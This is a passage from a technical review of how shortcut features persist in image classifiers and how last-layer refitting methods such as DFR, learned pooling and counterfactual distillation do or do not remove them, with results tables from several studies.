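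The researchers also used activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a feature responds to. DFR had given zero weight to some features that responded mainly to the patch or to irrelevant areas such as the image border. Among the features with large weights, some responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when there was one. In some test images, the refitted classifier as a whole still responded to the patch.

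A large weight on a mixed feature suggests but doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the patch, since another feature may cancel the unwanted part. A zero weight doesn't prove that a feature is useless either, because an L1 penalty also drops a useful feature if another one carries the same information. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero on the lesion task and 65% on Waterbirds. The researchers add that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not extend to other datasets.

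They suggest that some of the shortcut remains because logistic regression selects features poorly or because ERM learned the core features poorly. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Lesion type is clearly decodable to some extent, but a refit on at most 240 images could easily fail to find a better last layer.

### Information lost before the last layer

A more controlled experiment traces entanglement to one step in the network. A convolutional network first computes a grid of values for each feature, known as a feature map, which records how strongly the feature responds in each part of the image. Global average pooling then replaces the grid with its mean. For feature $j$ with an $H \times W$ map $A_j$, the last layer receives

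$$e_j(x) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{u,v} A_j(u,v).$$

If a map responds to the core feature with strength $c$ in one place and to the spurious feature with strength $2s$ in another, its mean is proportional to $c + 2s$. The two signals are separate in the map, but pooling combines them into the mixed feature $h$.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, replace the mean with a weighted sum,

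$$e_j(x) = \sum_{u,v} a_j(u,v)\, A_j(u,v),$$

in which a small attention module computes the weights $a_j(u,v)$ from the feature maps of each image. They keep the convolutional layers frozen and train the attention module together with a new last layer on 1,000 balanced images. The module can learn to give little weight to the part of the image that contains the shortcut, wherever that part happens to be.

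Their main test uses Dominoes images with ten classes of objects as the label and handwritten digits as a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. To measure reliance on each half of an image, they swap in the same half from another image and add up the absolute changes in the network's outputs. Let $E_{\text{core}}$ be the total change from swapping the object and $E_{\text{spu}}$ the total change from swapping the digit. The core effect percentage is the average of

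$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}} \times 100\%.$$

If swapping the object changes the outputs by 6 and swapping the digit changes them by 2, the value for that image is 75%.

| Training | Core effect percentage |
|---|---|
| ERM on data without the shortcut | 95.6 |
| ERM | 69.9 |
| DFR | 81.6 |
| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0 |
| DFR, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7 |
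| New last layer and learned pooling | 95.2 |

DFR removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit, while learned pooling removed nearly all of it, so the information needed to remove it was present in the frozen feature maps. When Chew and Wang trained the same module to predict the digit instead, the core effect percentage fell to 6.1, so the maps had kept the core and digit signals separable. Most individual locations in a map responded almost entirely to one half of the image, although the map as a whole responded to both.

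The effect of pooling on that information is less clear. The extra fully connected layer hardly helped, even though it can compute nonlinear combinations of the pooled features. This suggests that pooling destroyed some of the information instead of only making it hard for a linear layer to read. But 1,000 images may be too few to train the extra layer well, or to find the best way of canceling the digit across 512 features.

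Greater reliance on the core feature brought a smaller gain in accuracy. Chew and Wang report average accuracy over the minority groups, a more lenient measure than worst-group accuracy. This average rose from 75.6% with DFR to 79.0% with learned pooling, close to Group DRO's 78.9%. On five other datasets, the gain over DFR ranged from 1.2 points on CelebA to 4.0 on a set of computer-generated dog pictures. On Waterbirds it was 1.3 points, from 73.3% to 74.6%. All these networks started from random weights, which probably explains the low Waterbirds figures.

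Learned pooling needs the two features to occupy different parts of the image. It did no better than DFR on colored digits, where the shortcut, color, covers exactly the same pixels as the shape. The gain is also small on CelebA, where hair and the visible signs of gender partly overlap.

#### Features from earlier layers

The network could also lose the core feature well before pooling. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* tests this by refitting on features from every layer. It first fits a linear layer to all these features on balanced data, with a penalty that can set all of a feature's weights to zero together. It then ranks the features by the size of their weights, keeps a top fraction, and fits a new last layer to those. Worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

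| Dataset | DFR | Refit on features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| CelebA | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 | 69.7 |

Only the CelebA gain is clear. The HAM10000 gain is about the size of the variation between runs, and Waterbirds got worse by 1.9 points, several times its variation between runs. Even on CelebA, the 88.6% result is almost the same as the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from the last-layer features alone, so a more careful ordinary refit might have done as well.

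There is thus little evidence that models trained on the usual benchmarks lose much core information before the last layer. On Waterbirds, a refit that could use features from all layers did worse than the 92.8% reached with last-layer features alone. It could have matched that score by ignoring the extra features, so a good final layer existed that the refit failed to find. The extra features probably made it easier to fit coincidences in the small balanced set.

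### When ERM makes the features worse

Refitting can also fall short because ERM has damaged existing features. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue in *Freeze then Train* that whether this happens depends on how noisy the core feature is compared with the spurious one. Noise here means the part of the relationship between a feature and the label that no model could predict, for example because some labels are wrong.

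Their theory concerns a two-layer linear network that predicts a number. The label equals a core signal plus noise with variance $\eta_c^2$. During training, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with variance $\eta_s^2$, while at test time it is pure noise. The combination that minimizes the training loss gives the core signal a share

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}$$

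of the weight and the spurious feature the rest. This is the usual way to combine two noisy measurements: the less noisy one counts for more.

The simplest case is a network with a single feature, which mixes the two signals in the proportions $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. A refit can only rescale this feature. To bring the core signal back to full strength, it must divide by $\alpha$, which multiplies the spurious noise by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = \eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$. The test error is then

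$$1 + \frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}$$

times the lowest possible error. If the core noise has variance 1 and the spurious noise has variance 4, then $\alpha = 0.8$ and the error is 1.25 times the minimum. If the variances are the other way around, $\alpha = 0.2$ and the error is five times the minimum.

Ye and colleagues prove that, for networks with more features, the same expression is an upper limit on the error after long training if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. If the core noise is larger, they prove a lower limit on the error that can grow with the same ratio. Waterbirds is a favorable case for refitting because the bird determines the label, while the background doesn't match the label in 5% of the training images.

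A test of this on real networks used training and refitting data with some labels flipped, but measured accuracy against the correct labels. It compared refits on a pretrained ResNet-50 before and after ERM training on Waterbirds. It also included a remedy that freezes a quarter of the pretrained features and trains the rest with ERM. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Flipped labels | Pretrained features | After ERM | Quarter frozen, rest trained |
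|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| 2% | 92.9 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| 4% | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| 6% | 93.0 | 90.8 | 92.8 |
| 8% | 92.7 | 88.5 | 92.7 |
| 10% | 93.1 | 87.6 | 92.4 |

ERM helped a little when the labels were clean and did harm once the core noise exceeded the 5% spurious noise, as the theory predicts. The decline must come from worse features rather than noisy labels in the refit, because refits on the pretrained features had the same noise and stayed at about 93%. Refits after ERM still reached 87.6%, so the features retained bird information, but a linear layer fitted on that data could use less of it.

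These figures are not comparable with other Waterbirds results, because Ye and colleagues define only two groups, one per background. Flipped labels make the usual four groups unreliable. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would have zero worst-group accuracy with four groups but about 78% with two. This seems to have happened with the features from one robust training method, which gave exactly 77.8% at every noise level from 6% up. The method concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, many of which have flipped labels.

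The effect was larger on Dominoes images, where ERM changed the result by anywhere from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on the noise in each half. It was weaker on CelebA. With 6% spurious noise and 10% flipped labels, ERM should have done harm there, but it still improved the refit by half a point. Comparing noise levels is therefore only a rough guide to when ERM damages features. ERM also helped more on CelebA than on Waterbirds in the earlier pretraining controls.

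### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

In Kirichenko and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, refitting worked well against backgrounds and much less well against texture.

The background experiments used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. A last layer fitted to ordinary photographs was right on 92% of objects against black but only 86% of objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so the features were sufficient to identify the objects, but the backgrounds interfered. After the last layer was refitted on pasted images, the predicted class stayed the same when the background changed for 92.4% of images, up from 87.5%. The refit also helped with painted backgrounds.

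The reported share of predictions that matched the class of a random background instead of the object's class fell from 14.8% to 11.2% after refitting. But the original classifier was 86% accurate, so it made errors on only about 14% of images, too few to account for the 14.8%. The count probably includes images whose random background happened to come from the object's own class. With nine classes, that would be about 11% of images, in which case refitting removed nearly all predictions based on the background. The features needed to ignore backgrounds were evidently decodable.

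A reliance on texture is harder to correct by refitting. ImageNet classifiers tend to go by texture when it conflicts with shape, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions on such pictures that follow the shape. To raise it, researchers train on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that replaces each photograph's original texture with the style of a painting. The next table gives percentages for training a whole ResNet-50 and for refitting only the last layer of an ordinary one.

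| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 21.4 | 76.0 |
| Last layer refitted on stylized images | 34.0 | 65.1 |
| Whole network trained on stylized images | 81.4 | 60.3 |
| Last layer refitted on both kinds | 30.6 | 74.5 |
| Whole network trained on both kinds | 34.7 | 74.6 |

Refitting on stylized images closed only 21% of the gap to full training on the same kind of data, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 11 points. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain this, because the refit used 1.2 million images and no regularization penalty. The ordinary network has some shape information that a linear layer can use, but most of the gain from full training seems to require different features. This is the best evidence here for a core feature that is not linearly decodable, or not present at all.

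A low shape bias doesn't prove that a network's shape features are poor, because shape bias depends partly on the last layer's weights. The refit minimized classification loss on stylized images, and the layer that does this best need not be the one with the highest shape bias. On a mixture of stylized images and ordinary photographs, refitting recovered 69% of a much smaller gap in shape bias. Kirichenko and colleagues also point to another network, trained on both kinds of image and then further on ordinary photographs. Its shape bias was only 20.5%, although other tests suggest that it had learned better shape features.

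### Refitting on eight examples per group

Delzer and Bender tested DFR with very little data in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026) and found only modest improvements. Most of their training sets have 800 images, with eight in each minority group, and the validation sets have two per minority group. They trained the ResNet-18 classifiers from random weights.

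Four of the five tasks come in a symmetric version, where both classes have a minority group, and an asymmetric one, where only one class does. In Squares, the label is the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Smiling uses CelebA faces with a watermark whose opacity matches the label, and Blond uses the familiar gender shortcut. In Camelyon17, the color of the tissue samples depends on the hospital, and in Follicles, the size of the ovarian follicles is misleading. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column gives results for counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD).

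| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
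| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

DFR beat the uncorrected network on eight of the nine datasets, but three of those gains were 3 points or less. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to the same biased networks instead of training new ones, and it did better than DFR on seven datasets.

The version of DFR they tested lacked most of what makes the original work. To give every method the same data, they took the refitting examples from the training set, which left 32 images for every dataset except Follicles. They also continued training the old last layer, with no penalty, instead of fitting a new one. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so there was almost nothing to learn from. With logistic loss, the update from example $i$ is proportional to

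$$(1 - p_i)\, e(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At $p_i = 0.999$, the update is 500 times smaller than at $p_i = 0.5$, where a new layer with zero weights would start. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that reusing training images probably weakened DFR. On Follicles, the refit had 93 images per group, the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly, and DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method.

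Delzer and Bender also suggest that changing only the last layer may not be enough for simple features such as brightness, which earlier layers may represent more clearly. Their own results are evidence against this. CFKD uses a generative model to edit each image until the classifier changes its answer. If a separate classifier, standing in for a human expert, finds that the true label hasn't changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. The added images therefore tend to differ from the originals in the shortcut but not in the core feature. Delzer and Bender then retrained only the last layer on the enlarged set.

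DFR and CFKD started from the same frozen features, but on symmetric Squares DFR reached 4.8% and CFKD reached 88.3%. The brightness of the square was therefore linearly decodable from those features, and DFR failed to find the right weights from eight examples per group. The same applies to much of the shortfall on Smiling and Blond. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did worse than the uncorrected network while DFR reached 60.5%, so there CFKD failed to find a better last layer despite having more images.
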